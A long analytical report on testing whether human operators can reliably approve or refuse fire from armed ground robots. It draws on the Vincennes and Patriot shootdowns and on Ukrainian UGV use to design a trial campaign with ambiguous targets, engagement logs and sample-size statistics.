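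Some people doubted that the aircraft was a fighter. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless. But his ship was not in the aircraft's path or in the gunfight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stress.

The reviewers, all Americans judging their own side, disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who ran the regional command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that one report had determined the decision to fire, and he held Iran mainly responsible. The defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. Fogarty found no negligence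 by American personnel.

Fogarty's recommendations are more useful to testers than his verdict. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen and making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. He also suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners. He made that suggestion thirty years before Wingman's crews were scored only on the targets they hit.

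### The Patriot batteries, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply, and fired.

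The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because an aircraft starting its descent fit the broad criteria meant to cover such missiles from all over the world. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked wider data on friendly aircraft. They also hadn't loaded the codes for one type of IFF. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its cockpit did not display.

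The American account puts more weight on that fault. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, so an army that tests only whether operators obey procedure would have passed them. But the board also listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors.

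On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to a press report on Central Command's findings, reposted by the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. The matching reports made operators at all three places more confident, though two batteries of the same type watching the same aircraft are likely to make the same error. A UGV operator could be misled in the same way if two robots running the same recogniser both label a spade as a rifle.

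CBS-11 News (2004) reported that friendly aircraft had appeared as enemy missiles on a Patriot unit's radar in Jordan in previous months, and that nobody had alerted other operators. If that is right, the crews were trusting a system whose known faults they hadn't heard about.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that operating Patriot largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have nominated about four aircraft along with the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its nominations would have been wrong. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

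*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that Patriot operators already had the final say on firing, and cites Army investigators who found automation bias throughout the Patriot community. That bias probably contributed to the shootdowns, but they can't show how much. A sceptical crew that saw a missile symbol, got no IFF reply and had one minute to decide might also have fired. The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures.

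### How far air defence resembles a ground robot

The crews on the Vincennes and in Kuwait thought the target was about to hit them. A UGV's operator is usually somewhere safer, and an army can accept losing a robot. It could therefore order operators to wait when only the robot is in danger, but not when soldiers at a checkpoint depend on the robot's gun.

Radar operators judged a symbol, a code and some numbers. A UGV operator may be able to see the man and what he is holding, which is better evidence if the image is clear. But civilians don't carry transponders, so the operator has no equivalent of the IFF reply that would have saved the Tornado. The operator may also have 5 seconds to decide instead of a minute.

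A crew can amplify mistakes as well as catch them. On the Vincennes, a false report spread by voice through a crowded room, which can't happen to someone working alone. But a lone operator has nobody to point out that the target might be harmless.

Even if an error rate existed for missile batteries, it would not apply to a UGV because of these differences. The problems that misled the crews could easily recur with a UGV: a signal attached to the wrong object, an important fact missing from the main screen, or agreement between sources that share a fault.

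### Lohatlha, a gun that nobody told to fire

In October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha, a South African army training area, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. A military spokesman first said the computerised gun appeared to have jammed and then opened fire, and newspapers speculated about a software fault. South African officials later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure.

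Nothing made public about Lohatlha shows that software chose the soldiers as targets or ordered the gun to fire, though people still sometimes describe the accident as a robot turning on its own side. The authorities do not appear to have published a full technical report, so outsiders can't rule out that the electronics contributed or tell exactly why no barrier stopped the gun.

The accident shows that even a good approval step offers no protection if a gun can swing and fire without a command, but it doesn't show whether people approve targets well. Mechanical stops and an independent way to cut the firing circuit address the hazard of uncommanded movement and fire.

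### SWORDS in Iraq and Uran-9 in Syria

The US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, which a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. No software suggested targets. In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, an Army programme executive, told a conference that a gun had started moving when it wasn't supposed to. Some reports turned this into a claim that the robots had pointed their guns at American troops and that the Army had then withdrawn them.

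The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, disputed that. It said the robots were still in Iraq and that there had been three uncommanded movements, all in tests before the Army cleared SWORDS for use. It blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down after overheating on a slope, which let the robot slide. Both sides agreed that a SWORDS robot had moved without a command, but they disagreed about where it happened and how serious it was. No independent investigation appears to have resolved the disagreement.

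There is no confirmed report that SWORDS fired at anyone in Iraq, so its deployment produced no known approvals to study. In 2019, Defense News reported that the Army had long resisted arming UGVs and had no programme that would lead to fielding an armed one. In an industry test that year, an operator fired a Javelin anti-tank missile from a UGV by remote control.

Russia sent the Uran-9, a much larger tracked robot with a 30-millimetre cannon, to Syria in 2018. The best-known account of its problems comes from a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, who spoke at a military conference that year. He reportedly said operators had lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, the control link worked over only a few hundred metres instead of several kilometres. The cannon sometimes fired late, and the robot could not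 shoot accurately on the move.

The account is more believable than most because it came from a Russian military researcher, who had little reason to exaggerate the failings of a Russian weapon. But the ministry did not publish the data behind it, and Russian officials later said that engineers had dealt with the problems.

Even a one-minute break in the link is twelve times as long as the operator's 5 seconds in the lane example, so what the gun did would depend on the safeguards for a lost link. The public account has no information on whether an operator had just ordered the Uran-9 to fire when any of the breaks began, or on what the cannon did next.

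### Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

The war in Ukraine has produced far more uses of armed UGVs than any earlier war. Shephard Media describes Ukrainian engineers building them for the "grey zone", where uncrewed systems dominate and movement is highly dangerous. Those who publicise these missions are mostly soldiers seeking support, governments trying to raise morale and companies seeking orders.

| Event | Who decided to fire | Link and delay | Who says so |
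|---|---|---|---|
| Russian robots with grenade launchers attack near Berdychi, March 2024 | Apparently remote operators | Not published | Videos, mainly from Ukrainian units |
| Robots and drones attack near Lyptsi without infantry, December 2024 | Remote operators | Not published | Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade |
| Russian soldiers surrender to drones and explosive-carrying UGVs in Kharkiv region, July 2025 | Remote operators | Not published | Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade |
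| A machine-gun UGV reportedly holds a position for about 45 days, 2025 | A remote operator | Not published | The Ukrainian unit that used it |
| TerMIT UGVs complete a mission, August 2026 | No firing reported | Can drive without a link | The manufacturer, TENCORE |

The Lyptsi attack used dozens of machines, including UGVs with machine guns. Operators controlled them from a distance, so "robot-led" means that machines were at the front, not that they chose the targets. The claim that one UGV held a position for weeks is plausible, because soldiers could withdraw it to reload and recharge. But the claim doesn't include how many people the operator saw, fired on or left alone.

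Ukrainian units have controlled UGVs by ordinary radio, satellite terminal and fibre-optic cable. These links can differ greatly in delay and in how easily an enemy can jam them, so if a report doesn't identify the link, readers can't tell how far the operator's view lagged behind events.

Some makers of Ukrainian gun turrets advertise software that detects people and keeps the gun aimed at them, and say a person still gives the order to fire. That matches the approval step in the lane example. But there appears to be no public, independent account of even one such engagement that includes the nomination, the time the operator took and the delay before the shot.

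The surrender in July 2025 is the most relevant event for judging whether a remote operator can hold fire. According to the Third Assault Brigade, one UGV blew up at a Russian position and another was approaching when the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held back the second UGV, and a drone guided the soldiers to Ukrainian lines. In January 2026, a Ukrainian video reportedly showed three more Russians surrendering to a UGV armed with a machine gun.

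If the brigade's account is right, people can recognise a surrender through a robot's camera and stop an attack. But these soldiers had time to write a sign, which is much easier to recognise than hands going up behind a wall for two seconds. The brigade also had an interest in telling other Russians that surrendering to a robot is safe. Nobody knows how many soldiers tried to surrender and died because the operator missed the gesture or saw it too late, since neither side has much reason to publish such cases.

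### Driving without a link is not targeting

In late August 2026, Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade used TerMIT UGVs with an autonomous navigation system called AI KIT. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that TENCORE said the route took 17 hours and claimed this was the world's first military operation with ground platforms under AI control.

The system described in that report drives the robot. It looks for roads or ruts left by other vehicles, and judges whether the robot can get past a fallen tree or a wrecked vehicle. A thermal camera helps at night. If the robot loses contact with its operator, it can continue the mission. The report doesn't mention weapons, target recognition or shots.

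A successful drive is poor evidence that the same robot could safely choose whom to shoot. A robot that mistakes a passable rut for a blocked one loses some time and can back up, but it can't undo a shot. If the link to the operator is lost, autonomous driving is meant to continue, whereas a gun that needs human approval has to stop. An armed robot with both functions would need to keep them separate, so that permission to keep driving never counted as permission to fire.

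Autonomous driving could still affect an operator's decision to approve fire. Suppose a robot drives for an hour without a link to its operator, then nominates a man as a target as soon as the link returns. The operator did not watch the village on the way in and doesn't know that the man has been digging the same ditch since morning. An operator who had driven the robot there might have seen him digging.

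### What a combat record can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The Vincennes case shows that a crew may misreport what its screens display, and the Patriot shootdowns show that a person with the final say can fail to stop the software's mistakes. Combat also involves conditions that a test range leaves out, such as jamming, missing equipment and a second, simultaneous fight.

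Error rates are much harder to get. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. Their other nine engagements were of real missiles, so the shootdowns were 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Neither figure is the rate at which crews approved false nominations.

Calculating that rate requires knowing how often the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and the crew held fire, and the public record doesn't include that number. If it happened eight times, crews approved 2 of 10 false nominations, but if it never happened, they approved 2 of 2.

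The evidence from ground combat has even bigger gaps. The killing of a farmer may go unreported because no friendly soldier reaches the body, and when an operator refuses to approve a shot, there is nothing to film. Armies also choose which videos to release. If operators made 50 wrong approvals in 1,000 and their unit published its ten best clips, their record would look perfect.

For the same reason, the lack of published reports of a Ukrainian or Russian UGV shooting the wrong target is weak evidence that operators choose their targets well. Reports of more missions don't strengthen that evidence unless they also cover mistakes and refusals to fire.

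### What an engagement log would have to contain

An engagement log records what the machine and the operator did in a form investigators can replay. The Vincennes tapes, an early example, held the aircraft's position and transponder codes second by second, and let investigators reconstruct every button the console operators pressed and what their readouts showed.

Without the tapes, the inquiry would have depended on memory. One supervisor remembered that the airliner was at 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that this was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. A UGV operator could also sincerely remember seeing a rifle before the shooting when he saw it only afterwards, or never saw one at all.

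| What to record | What testers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each nomination, with the exact image, label and confidence score on the screen | What evidence the operator had |
| When the camera took the image and when each message was sent and received, on a single clock | How old the picture was and how much delay the link added |
| Every approval, refusal, cancellation and unanswered request | How often operators hold fire, and whether they had opened the request |
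| The crew's voice channel | Doubts and false reports that never reach a button |
| The tracker's lock, the gun's direction and each firing signal | Whether the gun fired at the person the operator approved |
| The robot's full video, including objects the software did not nominate | Which fighters the software missed and which bystanders the operator couldn't see |
| The software version and its settings | Which engagements are comparable |
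| What reviewers later found out about the target, with "unknown" as a permitted answer | How many approvals and refusals were right |

Spoken reports are easy to overlook, but they influenced the decision to fire aboard the Vincennes more than any button did. The captain was told that the airliner was descending. The ship's tapes proved that it was climbing, but Fogarty, who led the investigation, still couldn't establish whether the petty officer had misread his console or others had misheard him.

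Reviewers also need to acknowledge the targets they can't identify. Suppose a unit logs 340 approvals and later identifies 200 of the people fired on, 10 of whom were not fighters. The unit might report an error rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if the other 140 were all fighters, to 44 per cent, if none were. Refusals have the same problem, because a man the operator chose not to fire on usually walks away unidentified.

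Operators may resist logging if commanders use it mainly to find someone to punish. An army could keep routine safety reviews separate from discipline, as long as people investigating a suspected crime could still get the records.

Some logs will be lost with the robots. A copy at the control station would survive, but it would contain only what the robot had transmitted. If the robot had sent only cropped stills, its full video would be lost. Such losses are likely to be most common in the heaviest fighting, where operators have the least time to decide. Testers should therefore count the missing logs and not treat the surviving ones as a fair sample.

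## Designing an end-to-end test with ambiguous targets

An end-to-end test follows a target nomination from the robot's camera to its gun, with a real operator in between who must judge whether the software is right. No army appears to have published such a test for an armed UGV. The illustrative campaign below uses invented numbers of people, scenes and errors, but its structure follows published Pentagon test principles.

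Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that weapons testers have concentrated on how well the machine performs, not on how its performance may change once operators use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now covers part of that gap. It sets procedures for operational tests, which are held in realistic conditions, of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. With an armed robot, for example, the operator may have to refuse a target that the robot has wrongly nominated.

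The manual doesn't set a number of trials, an acceptable error rate or a list of targets. It concentrates on software that learns from labelled examples, as target recognisers usually do, and excludes generative AI. If the robot used a language model to summarise each target for the operator, the manual's procedures wouldn't apply to that model.

### Three stages

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends alternating between cheap tests that cover many situations and expensive, realistic tests that check their results. Testing for an armed UGV could have three stages.

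| Stage | What is real | Targets | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Operators, screens and the robot's software | Filmed and computer-generated scenes | 60 operators, 200 nominations each |
| Inert robot | The whole robot and its radios, but no gun | Actors and moving dummies in a mock village | 40 of the same operators, 50 nominations each |
| Live fire | Everything | Moving dummies only | 12 operators, 10 engagements each |

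The simulator stage measures how often operators wrongly approve fire and which conditions make those errors more frequent. In the second stage, the mount carries a dead weight instead of a gun so that actors can safely walk in front of it, and a recorder logs the firing signals. The actors wear position trackers, which let testers check whether each shot would have hit the person the operator approved as a target.

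The live-fire stage is too small to measure error rates. If operators should refuse 40 of the 120 engagements and make no mistakes, testers could claim only that the rate of wrong approvals is below about 7 per cent. But live fire can reveal whether noise, smoke and recoil change how people decide. If the simulator results predict 4 wrong approvals in 40 and operators make 12 on the range, the simulator has probably left something out. The Pentagon's guidebook advises testers to repair the model then and repeat the cheaper simulator tests.

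For business systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) requires actual operators to perform end-to-end scenarios in a controlled setting before operational testing. Armed robots seem to warrant testing that is at least as thorough.

### Building the target set

The scenes have to include people whom the operator should not shoot, and some of them have to look like targets.

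| Kind of target | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear enemy | A man fires a rifle at the checkpoint | Approve |
| Civilian with a tool | A farmer carries a spade on his shoulder | Refuse |
| Civilian with a weapon | A shepherd walks behind his goats with an old rifle | Refuse |
| Friendly soldier | A scout who isn't on the map returns by an unplanned route | Refuse |
| Surrendering soldier | A fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands | Refuse, or cancel an earlier approval |
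| Wounded soldier | A fighter lies still beside his rifle, bleeding | Refuse |
| Decoy | A dummy holds a pipe at a window | Refuse |
| Mixed group | A fighter walks among four children, then away from them | Wait |

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and those whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight on or try to escape. The test set therefore needs a wounded man who is still shooting, because operators could otherwise learn to refuse whenever they see blood. Under the Protocol, people should also treat someone as a civilian if they doubt whether he is one, which supports refusing when the picture leaves this unclear.

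Firing at a decoy wastes ammunition and gives away the robot's position, but it doesn't kill anybody. Testers should count it separately from firing at civilians, because a combined count would treat both errors as equally dangerous.

Filming scenes in pairs makes it easier to see what the operator is responding to. The same actor crosses the same gap twice at the same speed, once with a rifle and once with a spade. If all the farmers in the set wore straw hats and the fighters didn't, both the operators and the recogniser could get every answer right from the hats rather than from what the men carried.

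The scenes also have to be new to the software. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers must have an independent data set that shares nothing with the data used to build the software, and they must keep it from the developers. The data set should contain unfamiliar examples and allow for misleading inputs. Operators also talk to each other, so testers need enough scenes to show different ones to different groups.

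### Agreeing on the right answers

Experts have to decide the correct answer for each scene before any operator sees it. Otherwise, a tester who knows that forty operators approved fire on a shepherd may decide that the shepherd looked somewhat like a fighter.

A panel could consist of two experienced gunners, an infantry officer, a military lawyer and someone who knows the region, who might point out that shepherds there carry rifles because of wolves. They work from the same written rules of engagement and see the pictures the operator will see, but can replay them as often as they like. They aren't told which person the software nominated. Each writes down an answer before the discussion so that the most senior member can't sway the rest.

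The panel should judge what a careful operator could have known, which may differ from who the person was. A man with a pistol hidden under his coat may be a fighter, but an operator who sees only a man in a coat should refuse to approve fire, and marking that refusal wrong would reward guesswork.

Some scenes need "wait" as the correct answer, because a test that forces an immediate choice between approving and refusing can't show whether the operator would look for more evidence. Suppose a wall hides what a man is carrying, and a rifle comes into view after 4 seconds. With an 8-second approval window, the operator should wait and then approve. With a 3-second window, he should refuse, because the window closes before the rifle appears. The panel therefore has to set a correct answer for each combination of scene and window.

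If the experts still disagree about a scene after discussion, testers can't fairly mark an operator wrong for siding with one of them. Testers should keep showing the scene but not count it toward passing or failing, and they should publish the number of such scenes. A test without disputed scenes would be much easier than judging targets in a real village.

### Varying the conditions

In the simulator, each operator gets 200 target nominations, including 10 that they should refuse or wait before approving. Testers tell the operators that the software makes mistakes, but not how many or when. The first false nomination should come after a long run of correct ones, since that is how operators would normally encounter one. Operators should also have other work, such as answering the radio and reporting vehicles, because those who guess that the test is about wrong approvals will look harder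 for traps. Testers can explain the full purpose afterwards.

The approval window is 3, 5, 8 or 12 seconds. Nominations arrive singly or in threes, and the radio link is either good or poor. Each operator does half the nominations rested and half at the end of a night shift. Half the operators start rested and half start tired, so that practice doesn't hide the effect of fatigue. The guidebook recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue in this way. (DoD Manual 5000.101 also lists "workload" as a measure, but it means how much work the system can handle.)

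If a poor radio link both degrades the picture and takes a second from a 5-second window, testers can't tell which problem caused the operator to fail. They can separate the two by varying only the picture quality while keeping the operator's viewing time fixed, then testing the delay on its own.

These four factors give 32 combinations. The 60 operators see 600 nominations that they shouldn't approve straight away, or about 19 for each combination. Even if nobody made a mistake in 19 trials, the true error rate could be almost 15 per cent. Testers can still measure the effect of each factor, and of pairs such as fatigue and short windows, by pooling the results. They should then run extra trials on the combinations where performance starts to fall. The Pentagon's guidebook notes that tests provide little useful evidence when everyone already knows the AI will fail or easily pass them.

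A separate group of 15 operators could work with a worse recogniser that gets 40 of 200 nominations wrong. Comparing the groups would show whether operators catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

Every operator should also do a session without the aid, finding targets in the video by eye. Suppose operators engage 60 of 100 fighters and 4 civilians without the aid, and 85 fighters and 9 civilians with it. With the aid, they engage 5 more fighters for each additional civilian. A commander who considers shooting a civilian ten times worse than letting a fighter go should reject the aid, even though it helped operators find far more targets. Testers can also use the two-detector model to work out what stricter software would have done alone.

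### What to measure

For systems with a human in the loop, the guidebook focuses on whether the screen lets people make informed decisions, which testers can determine only by counting the decisions people make.

| Measure | How to count it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | As a share of the cases where the operator should refuse or wait | Hundreds of easy approvals hide a few deaths |
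| Missed targets | As a share of all fighters in view, split into software misses, refusals and late answers | A crew that refuses everything passes |
| Correct refusals | Only those the operator gives in time | A frozen operator looks like a careful one |
| Decision time | The middle value and the slowest tenth | A good average hides answers that came too late |
| Approvals without inspection | Approvals by operators who never looked at the target | Lucky guesses look like judgement |
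| Shots after cancellation | Rounds fired after the operator cancels, timed on a single clock | The operator gets credit for a refusal that the gun ignored |

An eye tracker can show whether the operator looked at the man or only at the label beside him. It fits the test because DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. An operator can look without thinking, so testers also need a minimum time for inspecting the target. If none of the experts can tell the rifle from the spade in under 0.7 seconds, any faster approval probably involved no real inspection.

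### How an average hides the worst cases

Suppose the simulator stage gives these results for the nominations that operators should have refused. (Leave the "wait" cases aside for simplicity.)

| Approval window | Cases | Approved | Refused in time | No answer | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 150 | 3 | 146 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 seconds | 150 | 6 | 140 | 4 | 4% |
| 5 seconds | 150 | 15 | 117 | 18 | 10% |
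| 3 seconds | 150 | 51 | 39 | 60 | 34% |
| All | 600 | 75 | 442 | 83 | 12.5% |

A robot with these results would meet an overall limit of 15 per cent, though its operators approved a third of the false nominations in the shortest window. The organisers could lower the average further by giving more cases longer windows. If 50 of the 600 cases had a 3-second window, 100 had 5 seconds, 200 had 8 seconds and 250 had 12 seconds, the same operators would average under 7 per cent.

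In the shortest window, operators avoided a wrong approval in 99 of 150 cases, but 60 of those are in the no-answer column because the operators ran out of time. They decided correctly in only 39 cases, or 26 per cent. If the control software treated silence as consent, or if operators panicked and pressed the button at the last moment, many of the people in those 60 cases would be killed.

Testers should therefore apply limits to each time window separately, and compare each limit with the highest true rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence. For six wrong approvals in 150, the observed rate is 4 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 8 per cent. For fifteen, those figures rise to 10 and about 15 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the robot would pass at 8 and 12 seconds and fail at 3 and 5. If the robot also met the limit for missed targets, an army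 could restrict it to places where operators have at least 8 seconds.

### How many trials are enough

If the true rate of wrong approvals is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of wrong approvals is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a wrong approval. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. For the 1 per cent limit, a test that allows one wrong approval needs 473 trials, and a test that allows two needs 628. Testers must choose the number of trials beforehand, because if they keep adding trials after each mistake until the result looks good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

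A trial here means a false nomination, one that the operator should refuse. If one nomination in 20 is false, 299 trials require 5,980 nominations, and 2,995 trials require 59,900.

The trials also have to be independent, and those by the same person aren't. Some operators approve almost everything, so an operator who has made one wrong approval is more likely than others to make another. If each operator does m trials and the correlation between results from the same operator is r, then

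equivalent independent trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each operator completes 20 trials and the correlation between an operator's trials is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 600 trials provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. The table shows what 600 trials without a wrong approval would prove with different numbers of operators.

| Operators | Trials each | Equivalent independent trials | True rate is below |
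|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 30 | 20 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 10 | 316 | 0.9% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |

Sixty operators who each see ten false nominations are therefore better than 30 who each see 20. Using more operators also helps with a problem from the laboratory experiments, because testers can keep false nominations rare without making anyone review thousands of nominations.

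At that correlation, each operator's results count as at most 10 independent trials, however many he does. Proving a rate below 0.1 per cent would take at least 300 operators, and 435 if each did 20 trials. An army with a few dozen trained operators for a new robot can't prove a rate that low.

Testers have to estimate the correlation from other tests in which operators made mistakes, because a test with no errors gives no information about it. Scenes cause the same difficulty as operators. If testers use only ten scenes, and one of them fools nearly everybody, they will learn a lot from 600 trials about those ten scenes but little about how operators would perform in a village outside the test.

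People judging ambiguous targets will almost always give some wrong approvals, so it makes more sense to measure how often they do than to expect none. West Point cadets with a guide in front of them still followed wrong advice about aircraft about 8 per cent of the time. Estimating a rate of about 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes 246 independent trials, or about 470 if each operator does 10 trials.

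The calculations for error-free trials suit the gun better. An automated rig could test 2,995 cancellations in 25 hours, at 30 seconds each. Repeating an identical cancellation 2,995 times would test little more than one case, so the trials should vary the timing, the messages and the gun's position, and use more than one robot.

### Showing that the simulator can be trusted

Most of the evidence about operators would come from the simulator. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets rules for using simulations in operational tests, including those with people in them. A test agency must accredit a simulation, which means approving it for a particular use after checking it against reality. Before that, the agency must write down how much error it would accept.

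A simulator's accreditation doesn't cover every condition. The simulator might predict decisions well in daylight with an 8-second window but be badly wrong at night with a 3-second one. According to the manual, testers should collect real data across as much of the range of conditions as they can, and state the limits of the results where they have no such data.

Testers can't validate a simulation with the same data they used to build it. If engineers adjust the simulated smoke until operators make as many mistakes as they did in one mock village, the match with that village doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. They need to compare it with a different mock village.

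In this campaign, 40 operators judge the same mix of scenes in the simulator and through the inert robot's cameras, with half starting on each. Suppose they wrongly approve 10 of 100 false nominations in the simulator and 18 of 100 in the mock village. The margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 10 points, so the difference could be chance, but the result doesn't show that the simulator matches the village. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 365 trials in each setting if the trials are independent. The campaign has 400 in each, with 10 per operator. Results from the same operator are correlated, but comparing each operator's results across the two settings removes some of the differences between people.

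Running more trials doesn't correct a systematic error. If the simulator's screen is sharper than the robot's, 10,000 trials will give a very precise estimate of how well people decide with a clearer picture than the robot would give them. DoD Manual 5000.102 requires testers to estimate systematic as well as random uncertainty.

### Who sets the acceptable rate

Testers can measure the rate of wrong approvals, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. The manufacturer has an interest in a high limit. A commander knows what the robot is for but may care most about his own soldiers, and the civilians most at risk have no say. A civilian official who answers to the legislature should probably sign off on the limit for each robot, with advice from commanders and lawyers.

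When an error rate is stated as a percentage, it can be hard to see how many wrong approvals it allows. Suppose the army has 50 robots and each makes 20 false nominations a day. If operators approve 1 per cent of those, the fleet has ten wrong approvals a day, and at 0.1 per cent it has one. Someone who would readily accept "99 per cent" might hesitate if told that it meant approving fire on ten people a day by mistake.

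One standard is that the robot's operator should do no worse than a soldier with a rifle in the same place. This ties the limit to real performance, which testers can measure by putting soldiers in the mock village. The comparison should cover the whole mission, because a robot may watch a lane all day where a patrol would have passed through in ten minutes. If the robot leads to five times as many engagements with the same error rate, it kills five times as many people by mistake. The comparison should also include how many of the army's own soldiers the robot saves.

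Meeting the limit wouldn't excuse a particular shooting, because the legal duty to verify targets doesn't come with a quota of mistakes.

### "There's no time for this in a war"

Hegseth has argued for accepting more risk in buying weapons so that soldiers face less risk in fighting. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes his November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote in an October 2026 letter that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand and which to cut (quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*).

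Combat records leave out too many wrong approvals and refusals to replace a test of the approval step. But testing can delay deployment, and a soldier may die who would have lived if the robot had arrived three months earlier. That death matters as much as the death of a farmer the robot shot. Enemies also change their methods, so the results of a two-year test may be out of date by the time it ends.

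Most of the illustrated campaign is quick to run. The 12,000 simulated nominations take 50 hours of operators' time at 15 seconds each. Testing the inert robot takes about 33 hours at one minute for each of its 2,000 scenes, and the automated cancellation tests take 25 hours. Training operators, filming scenes and booking a range would take much longer, but an army can do those while engineers build the robot. Once it has the scenes and the simulator, it can test a software update in days.

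In December 2025, GAO, the congressional watchdog, made similar recommendations for weapons in general. It wants the Pentagon to involve testers in planning from the start, test repeatedly with digital models, and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

An army that needs the robot quickly could also field it in steps. It might first let operators approve fire only on vehicles and only with 12 seconds to decide, then widen the permission as results come in. If it has to field the robot after 299 trials instead of 2,995, commanders should at least know which conditions nobody has tested.

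### "They know nobody will die"

Every operator in this campaign knows that the figures on the screen are actors, dummies or computer-generated. Operators might behave more realistically if they were told that the video was live and the gun was loaded, but no ethics board should allow a test that makes soldiers believe they have killed someone.

Testers can make the decisions matter in other ways. They can use serving operators, have a friend at the simulated checkpoint call for help over the radio, and make operators explain some of their decisions to an officer afterwards. They can also vary the pressure and measure how often operators wrongly approve fire. If wrong approvals rise from 10 to 15 per cent when the friend starts shouting, it would be reckless to assume they stay at 15 under real fire. If they hardly change, that is mildly reassuring. Either way, the operators were not tested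 while believing the shot was real, and testers should report this as a limit of their results.

A test with volunteers can find failures that don't depend on the stakes, and engineers can correct them before lives are at risk. If the experts can't tell a rifle from a spade in the robot's picture with unlimited time, a gunner won't be able to do it in 5 seconds, however much fear or conscience he feels. If the experts can do it in 2 seconds but the picture takes 3 seconds to sharpen after the nomination, a 3-second window is too short for anyone.

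### Who is left to run the test

In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests independently of the services that buy the weapons. It issued both manuals, 5000.101 and 5000.102, in December 2024. The following May, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, he said redundant and non-essential work was getting in the way of rapid deployment.

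The land and expeditionary warfare team, which is the most likely to oversee an armed UGV, went from 19 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 4 in June and 5 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO's figures for the whole office add up to 89, 30 and 45 on those dates, though Military Times gives the starting figure as 126 authorised posts. The office also abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

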